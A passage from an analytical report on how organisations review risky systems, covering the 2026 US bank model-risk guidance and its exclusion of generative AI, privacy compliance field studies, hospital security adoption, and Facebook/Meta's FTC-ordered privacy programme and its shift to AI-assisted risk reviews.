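The main difficulty is that cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire powerful risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli used the previous year's score to predict risk, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation but not the effect of a cautious culture that lasts for years. Their index also describes the top of the organisation, so a bank could score well and still review a model carelessly in its London office.

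These studies support giving central risk staff senior rank and independence. They don't show that AI needs a dedicated review board, because the successful banks strengthened an existing function. They also don't support spreading the work among business units without a strong central risk team.

### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. In the cover letter to its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve attributes the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The agencies now emphasise a risk-based approach, in which each bank fits its practices to its size, complexity and models. The OCC's bulletin of the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), sets out the main changes in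 scope.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates using theory and assumptions | Only a complex method of this kind |
| Spreadsheets | Singled out as particularly prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in them is excluded |
| Fixed-rule software | Not mentioned in the definition | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it |
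| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mostly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | Each model at least once a year | Depends on the bank's risk |

Smaller banks may still find the guidance relevant if they use many complex models or have unusual lines of business. The OCC also states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. This could weaken reviewers' influence, because a validator who wants to delay a model can no longer warn a trader as convincingly as in 2012 that the bank's examiners might object. But JPMorgan's reviewers could have used that warning in 2012, and they still did not resist the pressure.

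The case for relaxing the old approach is reasonable. A small bank with a handful of simple models gains little from validating each one every year, and staff who spend their time on trivial spreadsheets have less left for the models that could make the bank fail. If reviewers have to document everything to the same standard, they can easily end up filling in forms without examining the models closely.

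The JPMorgan case raises a concern about the new treatment of spreadsheets, because dividing by a sum instead of an average is a simple arithmetic error. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model, since it used statistical and financial theory, and a validator should examine how the bank carries out the calculation. The danger is that a bank could register the mathematical method as a model but treat the spreadsheets that feed it as office tools. The validator would then check the formula on paper, leaving the spreadsheet cells unchecked.

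### How a definition can leave AI without a reviewer

The exclusion of generative and agentic AI creates a similar problem on a larger scale. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI can carry out a series of actions with some independence. The agencies say they excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. Older kinds of machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applicants, can still fall within the guidance.

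Suppose a US bank uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements and summarise their income. A conventional credit model then uses that income figure to calculate the chance of default. Only the credit model is clearly in scope for independent review. If the language model mistakes a gift from a parent for a salary, the credit model will calculate a precise score from the wrong income. The validation team may treat the income figure as just another input, the technology team may confirm only that the software runs, and the lending department may assume that the validators have checked the whole process.

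SR 11-7 might not have covered chatbots either, because it defined a model by its numerical output and a chatbot answers in words. But the Federal Reserve and OCC also said that banks should apply a rigorous control process to more qualitative methods outside that definition. In 2026, the agencies' position is that a bank's wider risk management and governance practices still apply to tools that the guidance doesn't cover, so the exclusion does not permit banks to use generative AI without controls.

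This general duty is sensible, but it leaves each bank to decide who will carry it out. Under the old guidance, a model had an owner, a validator and a date for its next review. A bank that relies on its "wider practices" for a chatbot has to assign those roles itself, or the chatbot may end up with no team responsible for it. A dedicated AI body could take on the work, and so could the model validation team if the bank extended the team's remit and hired people who know how to test language models.

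Much of the older method would also work for language models. Validators already test vendors' models without seeing the code, by changing the inputs and comparing the results with those from other sources. They could give a language model the same bank statement with the transactions in a different order and see whether the income figure changes. They could also compare a sample of its figures with an experienced loan officer's. Back-testing a chatbot's written answers is harder because a question may have several good answers and no single number to check, but a reviewer can still compare each answer with the bank's actual terms.

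As a safeguard, a bank can inventory every system that influences a decision or speaks to a customer, whether or not it meets the definition of a model, and record who reviews each one. The bank could then find systems with no reviewer before a customer encounters a problem. If the inventory lists only what the validation team already covers, a system outside the definition will be neither inventoried nor validated.

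The agencies have acknowledged that the question remains open. In the April bulletin, the OCC said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comments from banks and the public but imposes no duties.

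## When privacy and security controls become paperwork: field studies

JPMorgan's reviewers knew that the bank's risk model ran on error-prone spreadsheets, but nobody carried out their written plan to fix this. Privacy and security teams face a similar risk, because much of their work consists of policies, questionnaires and sign-offs that a company can complete without changing its product. This matters for AI because a company that chooses integrated review will usually give these teams part of the job.

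### Two accounts of corporate privacy work

Bamberger and Mulligan, two professors at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the more optimistic account. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) reports their interviews with chief privacy officers, the executives in charge of how a company handles personal data. They chose officers whose peers considered them leaders. For a later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. They told the law professor Daniel Solove that they had done more than 100 interviews in all, including some with regulators and with engineers at the same companies.

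Two decades earlier, low-level managers with little influence had handled privacy, and executives had mostly ignored it. Bamberger and Mulligan found senior officers at the leading American and German companies who had access to the board of directors and kept in close touch with regulators and campaigners. These officers treated the law as a minimum and tried to meet customers' expectations as well. They also relied on trained staff inside the business units, who could raise a problem while a product was still being designed. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and another 300 in the business units who handled it as part of their jobs.

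This is a hybrid design, with a strong central office and specialists spread through the company. In French and Spanish companies, privacy staff were more isolated from the rest of the business, and the two professors described the work there to Solove as "check-the-box".

Their best example of a company that improved is Yahoo. In 2004, it gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later, it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. The law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy and law-enforcement staff more power and money. That may explain the difference, though Yahoo had also faced lawsuits and a humiliating hearing in Congress, which could have made its executives more cautious even without the staffing changes.

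In *Designing Without Privacy*, the law professor Ari Ezra Waldman (2018) asked whether the privacy officers' ideas reached the people who build the products. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers, and based the article on those who had worked for high-tech companies. He also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms, whose work included writing privacy policies for clients.

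Most of the technologists had a much narrower idea of privacy than the officers did. Some thought it meant telling users what happens to their data, and others equated it with encryption. Many did not know of any checklist or assessment for building privacy into their work. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case in a five-minute talk. Several had never met anyone from a privacy team, and one knew his group had a privacy contact but had never heard from him. When a privacy question came up, the engineers usually settled it themselves.

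Members of Google's privacy team were supposed to work with the designers. Former employees told Waldman that the team often acted instead as a separate department that cleared products at the end, and that it mainly asked whether anyone could hack them. One recalled a manager saying, "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". The team may have had the power to stop a launch, but the former employees said its members did not want to get in the way.

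Waldman also points to products that reached the public with obvious privacy faults. The first release of the game Pokémon Go had full access to the Google account of any player who signed in with one. Its developers called this an error. Snapchat promised that messages would disappear, but recipients could save them in several ways. These cases show that something went wrong before launch, but they are weaker evidence about review because Waldman does not establish who, if anyone, had checked the products.

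### Why the interviews gave different answers

The disagreement probably comes partly from whom the researchers asked. A chief privacy officer can truthfully say that every business unit has a privacy specialist, while an engineer in one of those units may truthfully say that the specialist never came to a meeting. The officer also has a reason to believe that the system works, because he or she built it.

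The companies differed too. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out leaders and did not intend their results to describe companies in general. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, says their account draws on nine leading privacy professionals. The technologists he interviewed came from companies of all sizes, including start-ups that had hardly thought about privacy. He found about a third of them through other interviewees and others at technology conferences or through a professional network, and he warns that they do not represent all engineers. Many were describing former employers, so they might have remembered the frustrations better than the uneventful meetings, or have left before things improved.

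The interviewees' job titles can't explain everything, since the Berkeley professors also interviewed engineers. But those engineers worked at companies selected for their admired privacy officers. An engineer can also be unaware of a successful intervention. If a privacy specialist persuades a product manager to drop a feature, the programmer may get fewer tasks and never learn why.

Waldman asks whether companies had fully put the officers' vision into practice, without saying that the earlier research was wrong. His interviews are good evidence that some had not. Engineers are the better witnesses on that question because they know what they built. Neither Waldman nor the earlier researchers counted failures, so the interviews can't give a catch rate for either arrangement. In a stronger study, researchers would pick twenty recent launches at one company, ask the privacy officer and the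 engineers separately what the review changed, and check their answers against the design documents.

The role of the embedded specialist still seems unsettled. Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 privacy engineers in the United States, who build privacy protection into systems. They describe a loosely defined role whose duties, required skills and position in the organisation vary widely. An insurer that hires a privacy engineer for its chatbot therefore still has to define the job, including whether this person can delay the launch or only comment on it.

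### How a duty turns into a form

In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman explains how honest people can produce empty compliance. He drew on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and executives of companies that sell compliance products, along with product demonstrations and industry literature. He borrows the explanation from Lauren Edelman, who studied why workplace discrimination persisted in the United States fifty years after Congress banned it.

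The ban did not define discrimination, so employers' lawyers and personnel departments had to decide what it required. They tended to see the problem as a risk of lawsuits. They wrote policies, ran training courses, appointed diversity officers and set up complaints procedures, and other employers copied these measures. Judges then began to treat the measures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. In 1998, the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing, in part, that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. A complaints procedure could help show this. Edelman found that courts sometimes accepted the procedure without asking whether it worked.

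The same thing could happen to the insurer's chatbot in a few months:

1. A regulator tells insurers to make sure that automated answers are accurate and fair. It does not say how accurate, or how to measure it.
2. The compliance department turns this into an assessment form with thirty questions. One asks whether the project team has tested the chatbot's accuracy.
3. Head office tracks how many projects have completed the form. The project manager now needs a finished form by Friday, and the vendor's brochure mentions a test, so he ticks "yes".
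4. The release manager sees that the assessment is complete and approves the launch.
5. A year later, an auditor asks whether the chatbot had an assessment. The insurer produces the form, and the auditor records that the control is working.

Nobody has asked the chatbot about floods. This happened without anyone lying, except perhaps by interpreting one question generously. Each person relied on the previous person's document, and each document seemed to prove more than the last, even though it was further removed from the chatbot.

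Forms displace substantive review because they are quick to check. An auditor can confirm in a minute that a form exists, but checking whether the answers are right might take a week and require someone who knows the policies. Software makes the problem worse when it generates the records automatically. Waldman argues that clear rules don't necessarily help, because a rule that requires a procedure is even easier to satisfy on paper than one that requires a result.

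The Berkeley research suggests a more hopeful view of vague law. Because American privacy law was incomplete, executives had to rely on their privacy officers' judgement, which gave good officers room to do more than the law required. Bamberger and Mulligan use "managerialization" to mean making privacy part of ordinary business decisions, which they recommend, while Waldman uses it to mean letting business priorities decide what the law requires.

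Both outcomes are plausible, and which one occurs probably depends on what the people who fill the gap are rewarded for. A privacy officer who answers to the directors for harm to customers will complete an assessment differently from one whose bonus depends on having none overdue. Waldman notes in *Industry Unbound* that technology companies have spent millions of dollars and hired thousands of privacy professionals, lawyers and vendors. That spending could support either kind of work.

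Paperwork also has uses. A form can remind a busy engineer of something she would have forgotten, and a signed answer is a record of who knew what. Waldman accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect people, and that a written policy can be a first step towards changing how a company behaves. Problems start when the company stops checking whether the next steps happened.

### Security tools and data breaches in US hospitals

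Interviews can show how box-ticking happens, but not how much harm it does. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tried to measure that harm in American hospitals in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*. US law requires hospitals to protect patients' data but leaves them a good deal of choice about how. The researchers distinguished substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a security tool into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it acquires the tool mainly to look responsible. A symbolic adopter might buy a system but never connect it to its other systems, or never train its staff to use it.

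Their data covered 2005 to 2013, and the sample grew from 3,998 hospitals to 5,882, about 80% of the country's hospitals. They measured investment by counting how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. The median rose from one to four. They found 938 breaches in public records, equivalent to about 2% of hospitals in an average year.

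No database records whether a hospital adopts security controls in earnest, so Angst and colleagues inferred this from breaches. They used a growth mixture model, a statistical method that looks for hidden groups whose outcomes follow different paths over time. They specified two groups on theoretical grounds and found that two fitted better than one or three. The chance of a breach climbed steeply in one group, which they labelled symbolic, while in the other, which they labelled substantive, it rose at first and was then fairly flat.

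The predicted gap between the groups was negligible in 2005. By 2008, a hospital in the symbolic group was 5.7 percentage points more likely to have a breach in a given year, and by 2013 the gap was 37.8 points. The researchers had used the breaches to form the groups, so treating this gap as evidence against box-ticking is close to circular.

The symbolic group must also have been small. Only 121 hospitals had a breach in 2013. If the model was right that hospitals in the group had at least a 38% chance of a breach that year, the group can't have had many more than 320 hospitals. That is about one hospital in twenty, so the results don't suggest that most hospitals were pretending.

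The effect of the tools themselves is more surprising. The table converts the published coefficients into percentage changes in the odds of a breach for each additional tool. The last row assumes linear trends.

| | Group labelled symbolic | Group labelled substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a breach per extra tool, 2005 | 11% lower, but this could be chance | 46% higher |
| Yearly change in that effect | 6% upwards | 2% upwards, but this could be chance |
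| Implied odds per extra tool, 2013 | About 40% higher | About 70% higher, or 46% without the yearly change |

Extra tools were not associated with fewer breaches in either group. Angst and colleagues write in their introduction that security investments prevented breaches for substantive adopters, but their figures do not support this. In their discussion, they are more careful and describe avoiding a deterioration rather than making a gain.

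The result does not show that firewalls cause breaches, because hospitals with more tools may also have more data worth stealing. The researchers suggest that publicity about new defences might attract hackers. They checked whether hospitals were buying tools in response to breaches, but this did not explain the result. Better detection might, because a hospital that installs an intrusion detection system will notice break-ins it would once have missed, and so record more breaches even as its security improves. The study could count only reported breaches, and by one estimate the researchers quote, organisations discover just one in ten.

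The best evidence for the labels is that a hospital's characteristics predicted its group. Angst and colleagues tested seven predictions drawn from theories of how organisations seek approval, and six held. Hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group if they were older, smaller, religiously affiliated, part of a smaller hospital chain or slower to take up new technology. For-profit status had by far the largest effect, multiplying the odds by about 80, although the margin of error runs from roughly 6 to 1,000.

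The seventh prediction, that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, failed. Their odds were about 85% lower than those of other hospitals. The researchers then offered a sensible reason why teaching hospitals would take IT seriously, but a prediction is a weak test of a theory that can explain either result. Most of the other characteristics also have ordinary explanations. Old, small hospitals, for example, may have outdated computers and little money, and could suffer more breaches while trying as hard as anyone.

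The way the study counted breaches also raises doubt about its results. When a hospital chain had a breach, the researchers counted it against every hospital in the chain, because most hospitals shared a central index of patients. That is defensible, but it means 938 overstates the number of separate incidents. One bad year at a large for-profit chain could have strongly influenced the results.

The study found that the number of security tools a hospital owned was a poor guide to its safety. The number of AI policies or completed assessments at a company could easily be just as poor a guide. The evidence that insincere adoption was to blame is much weaker. A direct test would be to visit a sample of hospitals and check whether staff had switched the tools on, whether anyone read the alerts, and what happened next.

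### Do impact assessments change systems?

An impact assessment is a written analysis of how a planned system could harm people and what the organisation will do about it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires one before a company uses personal data in ways that are likely to put people at high risk. Many companies are now adapting these assessments to AI, so it matters whether they change what companies build.

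The two sets of privacy interviews disagree on almost exactly this point. Some officers in the Berkeley research had assessment tools with questions for designers to answer as they worked, and checkpoints that a project had to pass. Waldman found that at many of his interviewees' companies, such tools either did not exist or went unused. An engineer from a sharing-economy company said such tools would have helped the team avoid some problems, but nobody had ever offered any. This suggests that some engineers would welcome a good assessment.

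Neither interview study followed individual assessments through to the finished product. To do that, a company would need to save the design from before the assessment, list the changes the assessor asked for, and check later which ones the engineers made. Bank supervisors suggested something similar in 2011 when they told banks to look for cases where validation had changed a model.

Counting the changes that result from an assessment can be misleading. As with change boards, the count may be low because the team fixed the problems before the review, or it may be high only because of edits to the wording of a privacy notice. It is more useful to record changes that affect what the system does to people, such as deleting a category of data, adding a human check or abandoning a feature.

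Timing also matters. If the insurer assesses its chatbot while choosing a vendor, it can still pick a system that shows which policy document each answer came from. If it does the assessment a week before launch, with the advertising already booked, the easiest response to any concern is to add another sentence to the terms and conditions. The former Google employees described a late review, at the end of the design process.

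### Telling a real check from a formal one

A simple test for box-ticking is to ask which answers to each question on the form would stop the project or change the design. The table applies this test to the chatbot.

| | Formal check | Substantive check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of accuracy | The project manager ticks "tested" | A compliance officer asks 100 questions about pairs of similar policies |
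| Effect of a bad result | The form records a "medium" risk and the project continues | More than an agreed number of wrong answers blocks the launch |
| Promised repairs | The project manager enters a completion date | The officer asks the failed questions again |
| New model from the vendor | The old form stays valid until the annual renewal | The officer repeats the test before customers use the new model |

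The approach in the right-hand column costs more, and an insurer could not afford it for every spreadsheet and search tool, so it would have to choose which systems warrant it. For the others, a short form clearly labeled as only a record is better than a long one that looks like a test.

Even a substantive check can be bad at finding faults. A company can measure this by planting some. Suppose the insurer's engineers hide 20 faults in test versions of several systems, such as a chatbot that confuses two policies or a claims model that uses a customer's postcode when it should not. The reviewers know that the exercise takes place every year but not which systems are involved. If they find 12 of the faults, they have caught 60%. The company can calculate this rate because it knows the total number of faults, which a review board's ordinary records do not show.

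Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and reviewers may try harder if they suspect a test. The exercise also covers only the kinds of fault the engineers thought of. But reviewers who only read forms would probably find very few of the planted faults, since the forms would describe how their builders intended the systems to work.

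## Facebook's privacy programme before and after its 2019 settlement

Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, has reorganised its privacy reviews twice since 2012. In 2019 it agreed to replace a review run by staff from several departments with a much larger programme under stronger outside oversight. In 2025 it began handing most routine decisions to AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had a binding order against the company throughout, so more of the record is public than for most companies.

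### The 2012 order and the outside assessments

The FTC's first case concerned outside apps that ran on Facebook, such as games and birthday reminders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission*, an app's developer could by default collect data about a user's friends as well as the user, even if the friends had limited their information to "Only Friends". The FTC therefore considered the privacy settings deceptive.

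The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed. It also required a written privacy programme, with named staff in charge, an assessment of foreseeable risks, controls to address them and regular testing. An independent professional had to assess the programme after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years, and to certify that the controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy.

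Facebook (2013) described the programme as thorough in a letter enclosing the first assessment. Staff from the privacy, legal, policy, marketing, product, engineering, security and communications teams met weekly to review new products and important changes to existing ones. Privacy managers also worked inside the product organisation. Review was mostly integrated, with a small central team under a chief privacy officer.

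Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor. Thirteen people from PwC spent fifteen weeks on site and held more than 65 meetings, but PwC gave an opinion only on a statement by Facebook's managers that the programme worked, using criteria that Facebook had adapted from an accountancy framework. By the next assessment, Facebook (2015) had defined its programme as nine such statements supported by 61 controls. PwC interviewed and observed staff and inspected evidence to check whether they carried out the controls. It expressly took no responsibility for whether Facebook complied with privacy law.

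When the order became final, the FTC told the public that Facebook would obtain "privacy audits", though the order called them assessments. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) explains that the difference mattered because an assessor needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, and in practice a written policy was often enough. The company also chose the standard and could change it between assessments.

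Facebook used this freedom after PwC found a weakness in its oversight of device manufacturers. Phone makers and other manufacturers got special access to users' data once Facebook certified them, but Facebook gave PwC little evidence that it checked what the manufacturers told it. In 2013, PwC warned that the lack of comprehensive monitoring made wrongly applied privacy settings harder to detect. Facebook then replaced the control with one that required manufacturers to agree to its data use policy. Signed agreements were enough to pass the new control, whether or not anyone monitored the manufacturers. PwC tested it in the next two assessments and reported no exceptions.

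### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 and 2015, the data analytics company Cambridge Analytica paid an academic researcher to collect and transfer data from Facebook. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US companies tell investors, the purpose was to create personality scores for about 30 million Americans. The researcher's quiz app gathered data about the people who installed it and their friends. Passing the data to Cambridge Analytica broke Facebook's rules for developers.

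Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that executives became aware of this in December 2015, and he has also said that the company learned of it from Guardian journalists. Facebook did not tell the affected users at the time. ETCentric's *SEC Fines Facebook $100 Million Over Misuse of User Data* gives Facebook's own figure of up to 87 million affected users. The story became a scandal in March 2018, when newspapers published a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account. These press reports, not PwC's assessments, prompted the FTC to investigate.

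PwC's third assessment covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, during which Facebook's executives learned of the transfer. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) and CBS News both report that PwC again found the controls effective enough to give reasonable assurance. CBS News could not tell from the redacted report whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

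Facebook failed to detect the transfer when it happened. In 2013, the company had described controls that relied on signs of misuse such as user complaints and apps without a working link to a privacy policy. These might have exposed a careless developer, but users can't complain about a transfer of their data between two companies they have never heard of. Facebook banned developers from selling the data but had very few ways to check whether they complied.

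Facebook had built its system to let developers collect data about users' friends, so the company did not need a review to detect the practice. In its 2019 complaint, the Department of Justice alleged that Facebook was still doing what the FTC had objected to in the case that led to the 2012 order, and that some developers kept this access until June 2018. Facebook disputed that it had violated the order. Better testing before launch would have made little difference, because the company knew about the practice and had decided to keep it.

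After December 2015, the problem was that Facebook did not act on what its staff knew. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2019) reports the SEC's allegation that more than 30 Facebook employees were aware of the violations. Yet for more than two years, the company told investors that misuse of data was a hypothetical risk. Another law firm, Constantine Cannon (2019), adds that Facebook misled reporters who began to investigate, telling them it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Facebook paid $100 million to settle with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations.

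The order did not require anyone to pass this knowledge on. Facebook had to keep for five years any document that called its compliance into question, but had to hand it over only if the FTC asked. When FTC staff sent questions about the 2015 and 2017 assessments, they asked how the programme covered companies that Facebook had bought. An assessor would probably have learned more by asking for a list of every developer known to have broken the rules than by testing another 61 controls.

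### The 2019 settlement

On 24 July 2019, the FTC and the Department of Justice announced that Facebook would pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a new 20-year order. A court approved the settlement in April 2020, so lawyers often call it the 2020 order. The FTC said it wanted to change Facebook's "entire privacy culture". The table compares the order's main duties with those in the 2012 order.

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
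|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | No specific duty | An independent privacy committee |
| Staff in charge | Employees chosen by Facebook | Compliance officers whom only the committee can remove |
| Certification | By the outside assessor | Also by the chief executive and compliance officers, separately, every quarter and every year |
| Product changes | Facebook designs its own procedures | A review of every new or changed product before launch, with a written decision |
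| Assessor's evidence | Whatever professional standards accept | The assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing |
| Assessor's reports | Every two years | Also quarterly, to the board committee |
| Misuse of data by outside developers | No duty to report it | A report to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days if it affects 500 or more users |

FTC (2019) presented the committee as a limit on Zuckerberg's control over privacy decisions. He and the compliance officers face personal civil and criminal penalties if they certify falsely. The FTC also barred the assessor from relying mainly on assertions by Facebook's managers, which PwC had used as the starting point for its work.

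Most of these changes make it harder for the company to ignore a known problem. The duty to report within 30 days is the most relevant to Cambridge Analytica, because it would have required Facebook to tell the FTC by early 2016 what the 30 employees knew. The separate certifications also help, because a compliance officer who has heard about a violation risks prosecution by signing. The order gives reviewers much less direction on how to find faults. It also lets Facebook decide how much risk is acceptable, so the company can approve a risky product as long as it documents the decision.

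### Following a product change through the review

As a hypothetical example, suppose Instagram's engineers want to show users which of their friends are nearby. The feature uses location data in a new way, so the company has to review it before launch. The product team describes what data the feature collects, who sees it and how long the company keeps it. A reviewer notices that adults could see where teenagers are, and asks the team to exclude teenagers and leave the feature off by default for everyone else. The team makes the changes, and the company records the risks and the reasons for its decision. The compliance officers include the review in a quarterly report, and the outside assessor can include it in a sample.

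NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), based on internal documents and interviews, reports that risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. The product team owned the feature, and the committee of directors oversaw the whole programme. This was the kind of hybrid Bamberger and Mulligan admired, with a strong central organisation and privacy specialists inside the product groups.

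Meta says in its *Privacy progress update* that it reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, or about 85 every working day. To handle this volume, it has turned earlier decisions into hundreds of reusable requirements, such as a deadline for deleting data when a user asks. Many of the Instagram team's instructions would therefore already be written. Senior specialists decide cases that no requirement covers, including some AI products, and the company then turns their decisions into new requirements. This should help Meta treat familiar risks more consistently, but it depends on somebody recognising when a case is unfamiliar.

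### What the new programme caught and missed

Meta hired a different assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, whose first full report was more critical than PwC's had been. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that in July 2021 Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme. According to the campaign group Fairplay, Protiviti thought fixing them would take "substantial additional work".

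In May 2023, the FTC used these findings to argue that Meta had violated the order and that the restrictions should be tightened. It described its allegations as preliminary findings that Meta would have a chance to answer. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2023) points out that the public version of the case is so heavily redacted that readers can't tell what the gaps were. They might have been missing records or faults that exposed people's data.

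Protiviti's report is some evidence that the stronger assessor worked as intended. It tested the programme itself and reported serious problems where PwC had reported few. But the programme was also new and far larger, so it may have had more gaps. The think tank American Action Forum objected that the FTC had relied on the first report in a two-yearly series when another was due within months. That is a fair criticism of the FTC's evidence about Meta in 2023. The 22 months between the assessor's report and the FTC's public response also show how slowly this kind of oversight works.

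The FTC's case also included two specific faults. The first was in Messenger Kids, an app in which parents approve the people their children can talk to. The law firm ZwillGen describes coding errors that let children reach unapproved contacts in some group chats and group video calls. The second concerned Facebook's 2018 promise that an app would lose access to a user's private data if the user had not opened it for 90 days. Some apps kept receiving data after that limit.

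Facebook found both faults itself. It told parents about the Messenger Kids errors in 2019. In July 2020 it announced that about 5,000 developers had received data after the 90-day limit, and said it had fixed the fault the day after finding it. But both faults had exposed users for a long time before Facebook found them, since 2017 in the case of Messenger Kids, so neither discovery would count towards the catch rate. They are also weak evidence about the mandatory product review, because both faults began before it existed.

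The FTC proposed to forbid Meta from making money from data about users under 18. It also wanted to stop the company from releasing new or changed products until the outside assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The assessor could then have blocked any launch on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Executives would certainly have taken this seriously, but a gap in one product could have held up harmless changes to all the others. Meta accused the FTC's chair of using "any measure — however baseless" against American business, and described its own programme as industry-leading. *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), the FTC's case page, lists a November 2024 ruling on the agency's power to modify the order. By January 2025, the FTC had not decided whether to impose the changes.

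Meta also looks for faults after launch through automated monitoring and a Privacy Red Team, whose members try to get round the company's own controls. It has paid outside researchers more than $25 million since 2011 for reporting faults. Meta does not disclose how many privacy incidents each method found, or how many were first found by users, journalists or regulators, so nobody outside the company can estimate a catch rate.

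### Handing the reviews to AI

In 2025, NPR reported on internal plans to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. If 90% of 1,800 monthly reviews were automated, people would handle about 180 a month, or eight to nine each working day.

The process would be much shorter for the Instagram feature. The product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and requirements. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but a person reviews the project if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. The team that wants to launch the feature would therefore also judge whether showing teenagers' locations was a new kind of risk.

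Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the aim was to simplify decisions and give product teams more responsibility. The company said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues" and auditing the automated decisions. According to NPR's documents, however, Meta was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. The documents indicated that the company's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union.

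Current and former employees objected mainly to the loss of independent scrutiny. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Meta says that privacy is also a core part of how it evaluates engineers. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected more harm to reach the public because products would launch faster and with less opposition.

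Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She thought AI could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need it, provided people checked the results. A reviewer who assesses dozens of similar changes a day may well miss things that software would catch, particularly when checking whether a change breaks a known rule.

Meta also disputed NPR's account. IAPP reports that Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations", and that Meta said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. But in October 2025 the company reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in privacy and risk management, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Protti told employees that automation meant "we don't need as many roles". *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees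 As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he said technology could now handle routine processes.

A change in who can stop a launch could matter more than the number of reviewers. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites an earlier report by The Information that privacy teams might lose their say over delaying launches. If they did, a reviewer who spotted the problem with teenagers' locations would have to persuade the product team to wait, much as the insurer's AI board has to persuade the head of claims.

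### How far automation had gone by late 2026

By March 2026, the system was in regular use. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) describes AI as a core part of a programme that conducts tens of thousands of privacy, safety and security reviews a year. The AI fills in documents, finds the relevant requirements and scans product proposals and code for problems. In most cases it makes a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious issues. This sounds like more human involvement than NPR had described, but Protti does not say what share of changes launch without human review.

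Scanning the code can reveal where a team's answers on the questionnaire don't match what it built. Meta is also putting some privacy rules into the software itself. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes controls that apply when a program accesses data. If an advertising tool later tried to read the locations collected for the nearby-friends feature, such a control could refuse the request, even if nobody had mentioned advertising on a form. Someone still has to write the right rule and test it, as the failure of the 90-day limit shows.

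Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but publishes no supporting figures. The closest numbers come from a separate Meta system that reviews code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

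Those results are encouraging about how the system sorts code changes, but they don't show that the software would do as well as a person on the same changes. The system chose changes that already looked safe, and those should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. As with the FCA's change data, a count of production incidents would also leave out a feature that runs without errors but reveals a teenager's location to strangers.

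Meta could measure how often its automated privacy reviews miss serious risks by sending a random sample of automatically approved changes to human experts without telling them the AI's decision. Suppose the system approves 1,620 changes a month, and experts find a serious missed risk in three out of a sample of 100. That would imply about 49 missed risks a month, although with such a small sample the true number could be from about 10 to 140. The audits Meta says it carries out may already contain such figures, but it has not published them.

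## A hospital sepsis alert: one fault caught by a committee, another found by researchers

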